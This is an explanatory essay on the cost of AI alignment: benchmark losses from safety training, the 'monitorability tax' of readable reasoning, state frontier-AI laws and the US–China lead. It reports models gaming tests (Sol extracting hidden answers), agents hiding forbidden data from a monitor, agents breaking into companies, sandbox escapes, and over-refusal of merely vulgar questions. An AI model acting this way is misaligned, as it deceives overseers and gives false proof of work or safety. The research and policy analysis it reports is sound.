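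Developers first train a language model to predict the next word in an enormous collection of text. The model picks up a lot of knowledge this way, but it doesn't reliably do what people ask. When someone asked OpenAI's GPT-3 in French for a story about a time-travelling frog, it produced three more requests for stories. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT:

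1. People wrote good answers to about 13,000 prompts, and the researchers trained GPT-3 to imitate them.
2. Contractors ranked between four and nine of the model's answers to the same prompt. The researchers used the rankings to train a second model, the reward model, which gives each answer a score r. The predicted chance that a person prefers answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B))), so an answer that scores one point higher should win 73 percent of the time.
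3. The language model answered new prompts, the reward model scored the answers, and reinforcement learning made high-scoring answers more likely. A penalty lowered the score if the model drifted too far from the version produced in step 1.

The last step can damage other skills because it changes the same network that holds everything else the model has learned, and it rewards only what the contractors compared. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the alignment tax as a model's score on general tests before safety training minus its score afterwards. A model that falls from 70 to 66 has a tax of 4, and one that rises from 70 to 72 has a tax of −2. Comparing two companies' models would not measure the tax, because they also differ in size, data and much else.

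### The first measurements

InstructGPT did pay a tax at first. These are the scores of the largest version, which has 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), on tests that included a few worked examples:

| Test | GPT-3 | After human feedback | After the fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reading comprehension (SQuADv2)** | 69.8 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| **Reasoning about facts in a passage (DROP)** | 35.3 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
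| **French to English translation** | 39.9 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| **Choosing a plausible continuation (HellaSwag)** | 79.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Continuing to train the model on samples of GPT-3's original training text during step 3 reduced the losses. Making the penalty for drifting a hundred times stronger did not work when tried on a small model. Some losses remained even with the added text. Without worked examples, the model scored 15.2 on DROP, compared with 27.5 for GPT-3.

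Users hardly cared about these losses. The contractors preferred the large InstructGPT's answers to GPT-3's 85 percent of the time, and they even preferred a version with 1.3 billion parameters to the full GPT-3. Ouyang and colleagues point out that the standard tests mostly involve classifying text or answering questions, which made up only about 18 percent of what customers used the models for. The training run also took little computing power, about 1.6 percent of what had gone into GPT-3.

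But the researchers had mainly trained the model to be helpful. It followed harmful instructions in most cases, and when they told it to be as biased as possible, it produced more toxic text than GPT-3 did. The experiment shows that a developer can make a model do what its user asks with very little loss of ability, but people in the race debate mean more than that by alignment.

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) added harmlessness as a training aim. Anthropic's crowdworkers compared answers for helpfulness in one set of conversations and tried to provoke harmful answers in another. The two aims conflicted. A reward model trained mainly on one did much worse than chance at judging the other. A model trained on both could learn both, and larger models did so more easily.

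The effect on general abilities depended on model size. Small models did worse after the training, a loss the paper calls severe alignment taxes. Models with 13 and 52 billion parameters did better than before on tests without worked examples and about as well on tests with them. Models already trained on computer code also got better at programming. Bai and his co-authors gave an "almost-categorical no" to the question of whether alignment training compromises large models' abilities. Askell, Bai and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion with milder methods in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021).

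These results are good evidence against the idea that alignment always makes models weaker. But they are old, and the models tested could not do the long chains of reasoning that have since become central to AI's value in science and programming. The raw models were also an easy baseline to beat, because part of what alignment training added was the ability to understand a request.

### A larger tax on reasoning

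Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, started from a model that could already follow instructions. Their main subject was s1.1-32B, a reasoning model, which writes out long trains of thought before it answers. They trained it to refuse harmful requests with one of two sets of 1,000 examples. One set paired each request with a short, fixed thought and an immediate refusal. In the other, the model's thoughts before refusing were long and varied. The researchers then measured its accuracy on difficult mathematics and science questions, and the share of 1,000 harmful questions that it answered harmfully:

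| Stage | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
|---|---|---|
| **Before reasoning training** | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| **After reasoning training** | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| **Then trained on immediate refusals** | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| **Or trained on reasoned refusals** | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The immediate refusals made the model safe by this measure but erased all the gains from reasoning training. The reasoned refusals lowered the model's score by 7 points and left it more harmful than before it learned to reason. They worked no better on two other models. One lost only a point on science questions, but its harmful answers fell only from 51 to 42 percent. The other lost 8 points and became no safer.

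This is probably close to the worst case. The safety training took about 10 minutes on eight chips, and the examples with a fixed short thought may well have taught the model to stop thinking as well as to refuse. DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose training process Huang and colleagues simplified, trains for safety and reasoning together in its final stage. The measure of harm is also crude. One of the questions the paper treats as harmful asks what the "f word" is in Spanish, so some of the measured gain in safety comes from the model refusing questions that are merely vulgar.

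Better methods reduce how much ability a model loses in alignment training. *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025) reports that merging models, which usually means averaging a model's parameters from before and after safety training, worked best in one broad comparison, although a slight loss remained. Other methods freeze the parameters that matter most for reasoning, according to *Mitigating Safety Tax via Distribution-Grounded Refinement in Large Reasoning Models* (2026). *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) adds artificially written documents to the text from which the model first learns, and finds only a marginal effect on general abilities. After reviewing work of this kind, *EvalSafetyGap* (2026) recommends measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that improving one must reduce the other.

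The table also shows that training in reasoning more than tripled the model's rate of harmful answers, although nobody intended to make it less safe. If training for ability undoes earlier alignment like this, developers have to repeat some of the safety work after each advance, and one who skips it to save time can end up with a model less safe than its predecessor.

### The price of readable reasoning

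By reading a reasoning model's written thoughts, a developer may notice a plan to cheat before the model carries it out. OpenAI found in December 2025 that monitoring these thoughts worked much better than monitoring only actions and answers in almost every setting it studied. It also found that models that think longer tend to be easier to monitor. A developer can therefore replace a large model that thinks briefly with a smaller one that thinks longer, and get similar ability with more readable reasoning. The smaller model needs more computing power in total, and OpenAI calls this extra computing a "monitorability tax".

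Suppose the smaller model costs half as much per word but has to write three times as many words. Each task then costs 50 percent more. This extra cost recurs every time someone uses the model, whereas OpenAI paid for InstructGPT's training once. It also adds to the cost of the monitors. A company short of chips would have to serve fewer customers or run fewer experiments.

Keeping a model's reasoning readable may also require a developer to give up some training shortcuts, since punishing a model for what it writes in its reasoning can teach it to hide its plans. OpenAI therefore aims not to put strong optimization pressure directly on its models' reasoning, and it publishes measurements of how well it can monitor them. In 2025, its researchers found no meaningful loss of readability from reinforcement learning at the scale then in use. But GPT-6 Astra's reasoning was harder to monitor,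 so developers may have to give up more to keep reasoning readable.

### The case for a negative tax

Some advocates of alignment research argue that alignment will become a competitive necessity rather than a tax, because a model that reliably does what people want is a better product. They compare it to renewable energy, which people long dismissed as an expensive luxury and which is now cheaper than fossil fuels in many places. Research brought the price of solar power down from about $100 per watt in the 1970s to less than $0.30. Their best example is training from human feedback, which researchers developed partly to make models safer and which every leading company adopted because customers liked the results.

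This is a good argument about methods that have already proved useful, and its supporters concede that not every alignment technique will. But many of the techniques they cite, such as training a model to criticize its own answers, are ordinary ways to improve a product. A government that subsidized alignment research for this reason might pay companies for work they would have done anyway.

A test of GPT-5.6 Sol supports part of the argument and shows how hard that part is to measure. METR (2026) tried to estimate the model's 50 percent time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with its standard setup. On one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer. On another, it used its intermediate submissions to learn what the hidden tests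 contained.

METR normally counts cheating as failure, which gives Sol a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 5 to 40 hours. If cheating counts as success, the estimate rises to more than 270 hours. If METR leaves out the attempts with cheating, it loses all its data on several of the long tasks that matter most, and the estimate is 71 hours with an interval from 13 to 11,400. METR does not consider any of these numbers robust. (OpenAI had to approve METR's report before publication, but METR says that it did not change its conclusions as a result.)

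A program that passes its tests because the model looked up the answers is worthless to a customer who wants one that works, and harmful if the customer believes it does. By METR's usual count, Sol is roughly on par with Claude Opus 4.6 and behind Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. A better-aligned Sol might therefore have been more useful.

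How much more useful an honest Sol would be depends on why Sol cheated. If it cheated on tasks it could have solved honestly, then training it not to cheat would make it do more useful work, and the alignment tax would be negative. If it cheated because the tasks were too hard, an honest version would fail just as often. The customer would at least know about the failure, but the model's time horizon would still be 11.3 hours. METR's data can't show which explanation is right, because nobody tested an otherwise identical Sol that didn't cheat.

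Some evidence suggests a trade-off between alignment and performance when models work together. Anthropic found that teams of AI agents produced more effective but less aligned solutions than agents working alone, so a company that cares only about results would choose the team.

### Can AI make alignment cheaper?

Even if alignment training barely harms a model, somebody still has to invent and test the methods. *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, March 2026) presented an AI agent that reduces failures such as flattery and political bias with little human help. In a larger study published by Anthropic in August, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents based on Claude Opus 4.8 work on ten problems, including deception, flattery, reward hacking and obedience to disguised harmful requests.

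For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read the literature, proposed methods, trained a small model for about 30 minutes per attempt, and shared their results. They were not allowed to copy good behavior from a stronger model. Three to five tests measured each problem. The agents' score was the fraction of the gap between the untreated model and a perfect result that their method closed. The results were combined across tests so that a method scored above zero only if it improved on every test.

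According to Anthropic, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 percent of the gap. They also helped on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. On all seven problems for which human researchers submitted ideas, the agents found a method that beat the best human one, taking 6.4 hours on average. The comparison is unfair to the humans. They had up to eight hours to write a proposal and could not revise it after seeing results, whereas the agents' figure is the best of roughly 150 attempts.

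An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, compared with $150 for a human researcher. The saving per project is smaller, since five agents running for the full 48 hours cost $960 and one eight-hour human proposal costs $1,200. Neither figure includes the chips for training. But the $960 pays for many tested methods rather than one untested idea. A developer with a good test for some failure can now search for a fix without taking experienced people away from other work.

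The fixes made the models worse at following instructions, the skill that made InstructGPT popular. The researchers rejected any method that clearly reduced a model's general knowledge, mathematics or ability to follow instructions, and Anthropic summarizes the results as improvements "without degrading capabilities." But the appendix shows that instruction-following scores fell for all ten problems, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of them. Because the test had only 200 prompts, the check could miss drops of up to about 11 to 13 points. Any one drop could be chance, but all ten are hard to explain that way, even though the same prompts were used throughout. The models had at most 7 billion parameters, so larger ones might lose less if Bai and his co-authors' finding about size still holds.

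In a further experiment, the weaker Claude Sonnet 5 worked on an early version of Opus 4.8 that had not yet gone through most of its alignment training. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet 5 had found a training method that used about 2,400 examples and raised the model's score on an automated behavioral audit to 65 percent. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, scored 72 percent. The result is impressive for so little data, but Sonnet 5 was optimizing for that audit, and Chen and colleagues did not test whether the improvement would last through extensive further training on other tasks.

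The agents also cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, they re-ran the same method, hoping for a better score by chance, but in some they tried to disguise forbidden training data from the monitor. None of the methods the study reported came from confirmed cheating. An automated researcher that hid its cheating better would be a more serious problem, because it could give its developer a false proof of alignment.

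### What buyers notice

All of this progress depends on measuring the failure. Agents can search for a fix for flattery because tests can detect it, and a company will pay for the fix because customers notice flattery too. Customers also notice when a model ignores instructions, invents sources or fakes test results, and they can switch to a competitor's model that does so less often. Competition should therefore speed up this kind of alignment, whether or not anyone in the company worries about losing control of AI.

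Rare failures give companies much less reason to act. Suppose a model does something disastrous once in a million tasks. A customer who gives it 10,000 tasks a year would wait a century on average to see this happen, and so has little reason to pay extra for a model that fails half as often. The developer would have to run about three million tasks without a disaster to be 95 percent confident that the rate is below one in a million. Chen and colleagues warn that some failures may appear only when agents work for days at a time, which makes even a few thousand such tests expensive. They worry that alignment may then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

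Hidden failures are harder still, because a developer can mistake them for success. Anthropic admits that its pre-release audits did not reveal misalignment as severe as its models showed in the hacking incidents. METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol misbehaved openly, since this suggested that OpenAI would also notice something worse. METR says it could become more concerned if future models show far fewer faults, because they may have learned to avoid detection. A developer that trains away only the faults it can see may get a better product but know less about its safety.

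Some work helps with both kinds of alignment. Removing training tasks that reward cheating, as Anthropic did in April, should reduce faked results and sandbox escapes, so it is worth the money even to a company that cares only about sales.

A company under pressure from a rival would look for savings elsewhere. It could shorten tests that take days, switch to a model that is cheaper to run but harder to monitor, or train directly on the model's reasoning if that raised its scores. Customers would not notice, and the company would look more competitive until something went wrong.

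## How much safety laws slow American developers

A law can make companies do safety work that their customers would not pay for. California, New York and Illinois have passed such laws for the most advanced AI models, and critics warn that such rules will help China win the race. How much the laws slow developers depends on what they require, and above all on whether a developer ever has to wait for permission to train or release a model.

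### What the three laws require

AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025) reproduces the law on which the other two were based. The law covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (a hundred trillion trillion), and most of its duties apply to developers with yearly revenue above $500 million. These companies must publish a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage, and if the incident involves the model helping with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading control.

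When a company releases a new model, it must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results. It can do this on the day of release, in the system card, the technical document that companies already publish with a model. Every three months, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally. It must also report critical safety incidents and may not retaliate against safety staff who report serious dangers.

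SB 53 has each company write its own safety framework. It sets no waiting period, requires no approval, and doesn't prescribe a particular test or level of safety. The state can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its framework, which is 0.2 percent of annual revenue for a company that takes in $500 million a year. A company that finds its framework too strict may weaken it, as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. Developers therefore largely decide how heavy the burden is, and the fines give them a reason to promise little.

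New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 but complained that it imposed broad duties "without adequate specificity." According to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), she had already agreed with the legislature on amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amended text (New York State Senate, 2026) bars large developers from developing or operating a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement on file. The statement mainly lists addresses, owners and contacts, and unlike a license, it doesn't need anyone's approval under the act.

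Illinois followed in July 2026 with SB 315, the heaviest of the three:

| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **In force from** | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027, with the framework and audits from January 2028 |
| **Deadline for reporting an incident** | 15 days | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| **Independent audit** | No | No | Every year |
| **Disclosure statement and a share of the state's costs** | No | Yes, renewed every two years | Yes, renewed every year |
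| **Highest fine** | $1 million | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |

Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the auditor checks whether the company has substantially met its duties, including the promises in its framework, but doesn't certify that any model is safe. The auditor may have no financial interest in the company, and the fee may not depend on the result. The auditor can see unredacted versions of published documents, though the company may require the auditor to read them on its premises and may restrict note-taking. Within 30 days of receiving the audit report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted copy. Since the audit is annual, no particular model has to wait for it.

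Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026), in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*, describe the state laws as an emerging patchwork, while Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes them as a common model. The second description seems more accurate for a developer's costs, because the required contents of the framework are almost word for word the same in all three states. One document should therefore do for all of them, although the forms and deadlines differ.

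Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws cover any developer, American or foreign, whose models people in these states can use. A Chinese company could still stop offering its model there and keep its home market, which an American company can't easily do. Only a handful of models exceed the laws' computing threshold today, but analysts expect about 30 to exceed it by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030.

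### Alexander's estimate, converted into days

In November 2025 Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimated the cost of complying with laws like SB 53 and the RAISE Act. He put the yearly budgets of METR and Apollo Research, two nonprofits that test models for dangerous abilities, at $5 million and $15 million. Companies pay higher salaries, so he allowed $25 million for a company's tests. He expected GPT-6 to cost between $25 billion and $75 billion to train, so the tests would add at most a thousandth of that. People who work at AI companies told him that staff, complexity and delay would cost more than the tests, and suggested 1 percent of training costs overall. He added perhaps another 1 percent for the outside audits and chip location checks that he had heard safety advocates might ask for next.

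Alexander put America's advantage at ten times China's computing power. Losing 2 percent would leave it at about 9.8 times. He left the result in that form, but he also assumed that a tenfold advantage is worth one to two years, and this is enough to convert it into time. If computing power grows at a steady rate, a cost that reduces the advantage from 10 to L loses log10(10/L) of those one to two years:

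| Computing power lost | Advantage left | Time lost |
|---|---|---|
| **0.1% (the tests alone)** | 9.99 times | 4 to 8 hours |
| **1%** | 9.9 times | 2 to 3 days |
| **2%** | 9.8 times | 3 to 6 days |
| **10%** | 9 times | 17 to 33 days |
| **25%** | 7.5 times | 46 to 91 days |

The price of the training run is the weakest number in this calculation. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026) cites a trend from the research group Epoch AI in which the largest single runs pass $1 billion only by 2027. At that price, $25 million in tests would take 2.5 percent of the training budget, and if staff and delay bring the total to ten times that, compliance would take 25 percent. The 25 percent figure is probably too high, because a company spreads a year of compliance work over several models and spends heavily on research besides the final training run. The people Alexander asked may also have estimated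 the percentage directly, in which case the price of a run doesn't matter. Either way, his 1 percent is an informal guess by unnamed insiders, and dividing $25 million by $25 billion does little to support it.

### Chip exports and the possible benefits of safety laws

Alexander is more persuasive when he compares safety laws with the export of advanced chips. He cites projections by the Institute for Progress, a think tank, of how much computing power the United States and China would add in 2026. Without smuggling, the United States would add 31 times as much as China. If smuggling continued at its usual rate, the United States would add 10 times as much, and if the government let Nvidia sell advanced chips to China directly, it would add about twice as much.

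If each country's total computing power followed the same ratios, a fall from 10 to 2 would set America back 8 to 17 months by the conversion above. That is roughly 80 times the delay from a 2 percent safety cost and 15 times the delay from a 10 percent one. The projections date from 2025 and the conversion is rough, but an error large enough to reverse the comparison seems very unlikely.

Alexander complains that some of the loudest opponents of safety laws, including David Sacks, also worked to loosen export controls on chips. The charge of inconsistency is fair, but it doesn't show that safety laws have no effect on developers' speed, because a government could restrict chip exports and also leave its developers unregulated.

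Alexander also argues that the laws might help the United States against China. His first reason is that measures to stop a hostile AI from escaping a data center also keep Chinese spies out. SB 53 requires large developers to describe how they protect unreleased model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) from theft, and to follow through. But it sets no standard of protection, and companies already guard files worth billions of dollars. His second reason is that safety advocates want chips that reveal their location, which would help catch smugglers, but none of the three laws requires such chips. He also hopes that American caution would strengthen the people in China who want their own government to be careful, which is plausible but hard to test.

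His last reason is that a small rule now could prevent a much harsher one after an accident. Suppose a serious accident would lead to a six-month halt. A law that delayed developers by six days would then save them time on average if it reduced the chance of the accident by a little over 3 percentage points.

The events of 2026 are some evidence against this. Alexander thought even a small accident, such as an AI planting malware that brought down a few websites, might cause a panic like the one that changed aviation after 9/11. But when Anthropic's and OpenAI's agents broke into real companies, federal officials responded with inquiries and letters. SB 53 was already in force and did not prevent the break-ins. It may not even have required OpenAI to report the attack on Hugging Face, since nobody was hurt. The only part of the law's definition of a reportable incident that might apply covers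 models that deceive their developer to get around its controls, and only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

### Krishnan's reply

Rohit Krishnan answered Alexander in *Contra Scott on AI safety and the race with China*. He agrees with most of Alexander's points, including the importance of chips, but not with his conclusion.

His main objection is that nobody can separate safety testing from the rest of a company's work. If engineers have to coordinate with evaluators and lawyers, each iteration takes longer. His example is Facebook, where the legal department has about 2,000 of the company's 80,000 employees. That is 2.5 percent of the staff, but he thinks they slow the business by far more than that. He grants that they may also prevent enough trouble to be worth it.

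Krishnan is probably right that such friction exists, but he doesn't measure it either. Facebook's lawyers deal with contracts, lawsuits and the privacy of billions of people, whereas SB 53 requires a few documents a year and one for each new model. Alexander accounted for friction by multiplying his estimate by ten, because people in the industry told him to expect it. Krishnan also suspects that brilliant young researchers would avoid a company with more compliance work. A commenter who knows many such researchers replied that most of them want to build AI with some care and that many have moved to Anthropic.

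His point about speed is more serious than the example suggests, because the delay from slower research grows every year, while the delay from lost computing power does not. If a law takes 2 percent of America's computing power every year and both countries keep growing at the same rate, America's advantage falls from 10 times to 9.8 times and stays there, a one-time loss of 3 to 6 days. If the law instead makes research 2 percent slower, America loses about 7 days every year, or more than a month after five years.

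How a safety law slows a developer depends on what triggers its duties. In SB 53, the triggers are a release, an incident, the end of a quarter or the end of a year. Running an experiment triggers no duties. But the law also requires a company's safety framework to describe how the company reviews risks before extensive internal use of a model, so a strict framework could hold up research. A cautious legal department might also require more than the law does. In both cases, the company has a good deal of control over the delay.

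Alexander's percentages measure spending, so they don't show how harmful a law would be if it made developers wait. Suppose a state required developers to hold every new model for 30 days while officials examined it. Even if the examination cost almost nothing, a month is worth 9 to 17 percent of America's computing power on Alexander's assumptions. The developer could continue its research during the wait, so the law would hurt customers and sales more than it would delay the next model. A law that stopped training for a month would delay the next model by the full month, and would amount to deliberate slowing.

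### Do the rules accumulate?

Krishnan also worries that regulation only grows. He argues that finance after the 2008 crisis, aviation after 9/11 and the approval of medicines all began with sensible rules and then acquired an apparatus that kept expanding. Since his reply to Alexander, the states have provided some evidence on both sides.

California and New York mostly scaled back their AI safety rules before they took effect. California's governor vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. A California State Assembly analysis describes that bill's successor, SB 53, as much narrower and "very light-touch." According to MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)*, New York's final act left out the audits and whistleblower protections of earlier drafts and lowered the fines.

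The duties have grown from one state to the next, however. New York gave developers 72 hours to report an incident instead of 15 days, and Pozza, Scott and White note in *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* that the state also created an office that can make rules. That office may add reporting duties without a new law. Illinois then brought back the audits, which have no counterpart in the other two states, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026). Alexander had expected audits only if safety advocates won "beyond our expectations," but the governor of Illinois signed them into law eight months later.

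So Krishnan was right to expect more rules, but these additions are still paperwork and inspection, and Alexander had already allowed 1 percent for audits and chip checks together. Even if audits cost several times as much as he thought, the loss is still days or weeks. The rules would slow developers much more if they kept growing until they required approval before release, as medicine regulation does. All three laws also let a developer meet certain duties by following an equivalent federal rule that the state has recognized, which could reduce duplication if Congress passes one.

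### Models, applications and China's plans

Alexander is relaxed about a small loss because he thinks China is focusing on applications, which laws like SB 53 hardly affect, rather than competing for the best model. Krishnan considers this too convenient. Liang Wenfeng, who heads DeepSeek, has said that he believes in superintelligence, and the Chinese government has often moved enormous sums quickly towards a new priority. China may change its strategy while an American law based on it is still in force.

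He lists five uncertainties, among them how fast AI takes off and how long China needs to catch up. If each can take four values, there are already 1,024 possible futures. He then reduces them to a decision tree:

| Future | Effect of a safety law, according to Krishnan |
|---|---|
| **AI improves itself, and China is close** | A disaster if it slows developers meaningfully, but a small overhead doesn't matter |
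| **AI improves itself, and America's lead is secure** | Little harm; if the best model matters most, even six months' delay might be fine |
| **Progress is gradual, models decide the race, and America keeps its computing advantage** | Basically free |
| **Progress is gradual, models decide the race, and China can catch up** | A small but real drag |
| **Progress is gradual, and applications decide the race** | Harmful if it slows the adoption of AI, otherwise fine |

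The first future frightens people who say every month counts, and its outcome depends on whether the law slows developers meaningfully. A loss of 3 to 6 days hardly would, but a 90-day approval process certainly would. Krishnan himself gives little weight to AI that improves itself without human help, and he concedes that most rules now under discussion do not seem to do the damage he fears. He also says that much of what people call safety work is ordinary engineering that makes the product do what it should. The two writers are therefore fairly close in their views of existing laws, and disagree mainly about what those laws will become.

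### What the first year of SB 53 can tell us

SB 53 has been in force since 1 January 2026, according to National Law Review's *California's SB 53* (2026), but nobody seems to have published figures on what any developer has spent to comply with it, or on any release it has delayed. New York's law and the Illinois audits started too late to have had any effect in 2026.

Estimates for other laws are a poor substitute. *Computational Compliance for AI Regulation* (2026) cites a 2021 estimate that complying with the European Union's AI Act could account for up to 17 percent of the total cost of an AI system. That law covers many more products than the American laws do and regulates them in much more detail, and in 2021 it was still a proposal. *How Much Might AI Legislation Cost in the US*, from the American think tank AEI, calls compliance estimates "notoriously unreliable." Its own figures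 come from chatbots that were told to play compliance officers and guess the hours they would need, a method that is hardly more reliable.

Accurately measuring how much SB 53 slows developers would be difficult even with their help. The legislature noted in the bill that the major developers had already begun to publish safety frameworks voluntarily. The law adds only the work they would otherwise have skipped, which may be little for a company like Anthropic and more for a less careful competitor.

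The delays that OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed in 2026 had other causes, and neither company blamed a state law. If SB 53 had delayed OpenAI by close to the 25 days of its two pauses, the company's lobbyists would have had good reason to mention it.

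## What would happen to the American lead if the United States slowed down

Existing safety laws delay American developers by days or perhaps weeks. A deliberate slowdown would delay them by months, and the United States may not have many months to spare. David Sacks said that every month counts and put the American lead over China at six to nine months, according to 80,000 Hours. If he is right, the United States would lose between a ninth and a sixth of its lead for each month its developers stood still while China advanced. The six-month pause that tens of thousands of people called for in 2023 would use up most or all of it.

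The case for speed is strongest if superintelligence gives its first owner a decisive advantage. A democracy that slows down then risks living under the rules of an authoritarian party, with no second chance. Someone can argue this while believing that alignment is hard and that American developers aren't careful enough. They only need to expect that Chinese developers would be no more careful, so that an American slowdown would change who builds the dangerous system without making it safer.

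Anthropic, whose chief executive wants to slow down, shares much of this worry. It expects transformative AI by 2028 and wants the US government to protect the American advantage in chips.

### What the pacing proposals ask for

In July 2026, employees of AI companies published the letter *Pacing the Frontier*, and in September Dario Amodei followed with an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside the companies, that the companies coordinate how fast they advance, and that governments cooperate worldwide. The first step is the only one Anthropic committed to taking without waiting for others.

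Amodei thinks democracies can slow down only by as much as they are ahead, so he also wants to enlarge the lead. Qian quotes him as asking for a lead "as large as possible" to provide breathing room, and he urges tighter chip export controls and action against Chinese companies that copy American models. Even so, he told CBS News that the "toughest dilemma" would arise if China chose not to slow down, as quoted in *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), the Russian state outlet Sputnik's report on Chinese reactions to the debate.

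Qian, who studies Chinese AI at the research institute GovAI, asked people in Washington how large a lead would be enough, and nobody had a clear answer. Qian thinks much of the unease comes from Chinese strengths other than the models themselves. China generates about twice as much electricity as the United States, but it lacks the advanced chips needed to turn that electricity into computing power. Some prominent Chinese researchers have returned to China, but of 100 who worked at American institutions in 2019, 87 still did in 2025. Qian's argument is convincing for a slowdown of some months, which would be too short for these strengths to make much difference. Over several years, China might build better chips, and its cheap electricity would then matter more.

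### How large the lead is

Epoch AI scores models on an index that combines many tests. It finds that every leading model since 2023 has been American and that Chinese models have trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14 months. DeepSeek-V3.2, a Chinese model released in December 2025, scored 144.6. OpenAI's o3 had passed that score in April, about seven and a half months earlier. But Epoch's uncertainty range for V3.2 runs from 141 to 147. American models had passed the bottom of that range at least ten months before V3.2 came out, and the top only about five months before. A single comparison is therefore imprecise, and the average is a better guide to the size of the American lead.

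Estimates also swing from month to month. NDTV reported that Britain's AI Security Institute put the leading Chinese open models, which anyone can download, four to seven months behind, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025. In July 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3, and Axios published an article headlined *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026). By late November Tom's Hardware was reporting that Chinese models might fall nine months behind. Estimates swing partly because every strong release narrows or widens the gap until the other side responds.

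Release dates also understate the American lead. American companies often use their best models internally for months before selling them, while Chinese companies seem to release theirs quickly. ChinaTalk adds two months to account for this, which brings the estimated lead to about nine months. Rendall and colleagues point out that AI is harder to count than planes or missiles, so two governments may well disagree about which of them is ahead. A president who doesn't know whether the lead is four months or nine can't judge how much of it a slowdown would use up.

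### How much China gains from drafting

American developers have about 16 times as much computing power as Chinese ones, even counting the chips Chinese companies rent abroad. According to ChinaTalk, the Institute for Progress estimates that this advantage alone should put them about 13 months ahead. Sixteen is four doublings, so each doubling adds a little over three months to the lead.

The measured gap is only about half that size. The institute attributes this to distillation, in which a developer asks a stronger model millions of questions and trains its own model on the answers. It estimates that distillation lets Chinese developers make up about 6.5 months, as much as they would gain from having four times as many chips.

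Copying is so much cheaper because the leader has already done the trial and error. According to Hindustan Times' *China increasingly depends on copying American AI*, American companies now use more than half of their computing power for reinforcement learning and related methods, while a follower can train on the finished results. A small DeepSeek model improved from 14.6 to 45.8 percent on a mathematics test after training on 800,000 examples from the company's own strongest model. Matching the best American models takes far more data than that. Anthropic reported in September that five Chinese companies had collected more than 180 million messages from its models in five months.

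Drafting includes more than distillation. A company that waits a few months can buy the same training tasks for much less money. It can also learn which methods work from published papers, new employees or spies. Sometimes just knowing that something is possible helps. Epoch AI gives the example of AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes. A small academic team came close to reproducing it within seven months, even though little was public about how it worked. ChinaTalk therefore suspects that drafting as a whole is worth somewhat more than 6.5 months.

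These figures depend heavily on the computing ratio. Just Security cites an October 2025 Federal Reserve analysis that puts the United States at 74 percent of the world's high-end AI computing power and China at 14 percent, a ratio of just over five. At three and a quarter months per doubling, that ratio would produce a lead of just under eight months, leaving almost nothing to attribute to drafting. The institute's ratio is probably better for this purpose, because it compares leading developers, whereas the Fed's compares whole countries. But the institute also had little direct evidence of what distillation achieves at full scale. Saif Khan, of the Centre for Technology & Statecraft in Washington, estimates that the gap could almost double without distillation. If Chinese models are three to six months behind, as the Hindustan Times article reports, losing distillation could set them back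 by almost as much again.

### Less computing power

ChinaTalk examines both pacing development and delaying release for longer. Pacing development by sharply cutting computing power shrinks the American lead less than one might expect, because each further step in ability takes several times as much computing power as the last.

The table applies the Institute for Progress's figures to cuts of different sizes in American computing power, with China's unchanged. Leads are in months. Nobody knows how the cuts would affect drafting, so the last two columns show two possibilities.

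| Computing power American developers keep | Lead from computing power alone | Lead if copying always recovers half | Lead if copying always recovers 6.5 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| **All of it** | 13 | 6.5 | 6.5 |
| **Three quarters** | 11.7 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| **Half** | 9.8 | 4.9 | 3.3 |
| **A quarter** | 6.5 | 3.3 | 0 |

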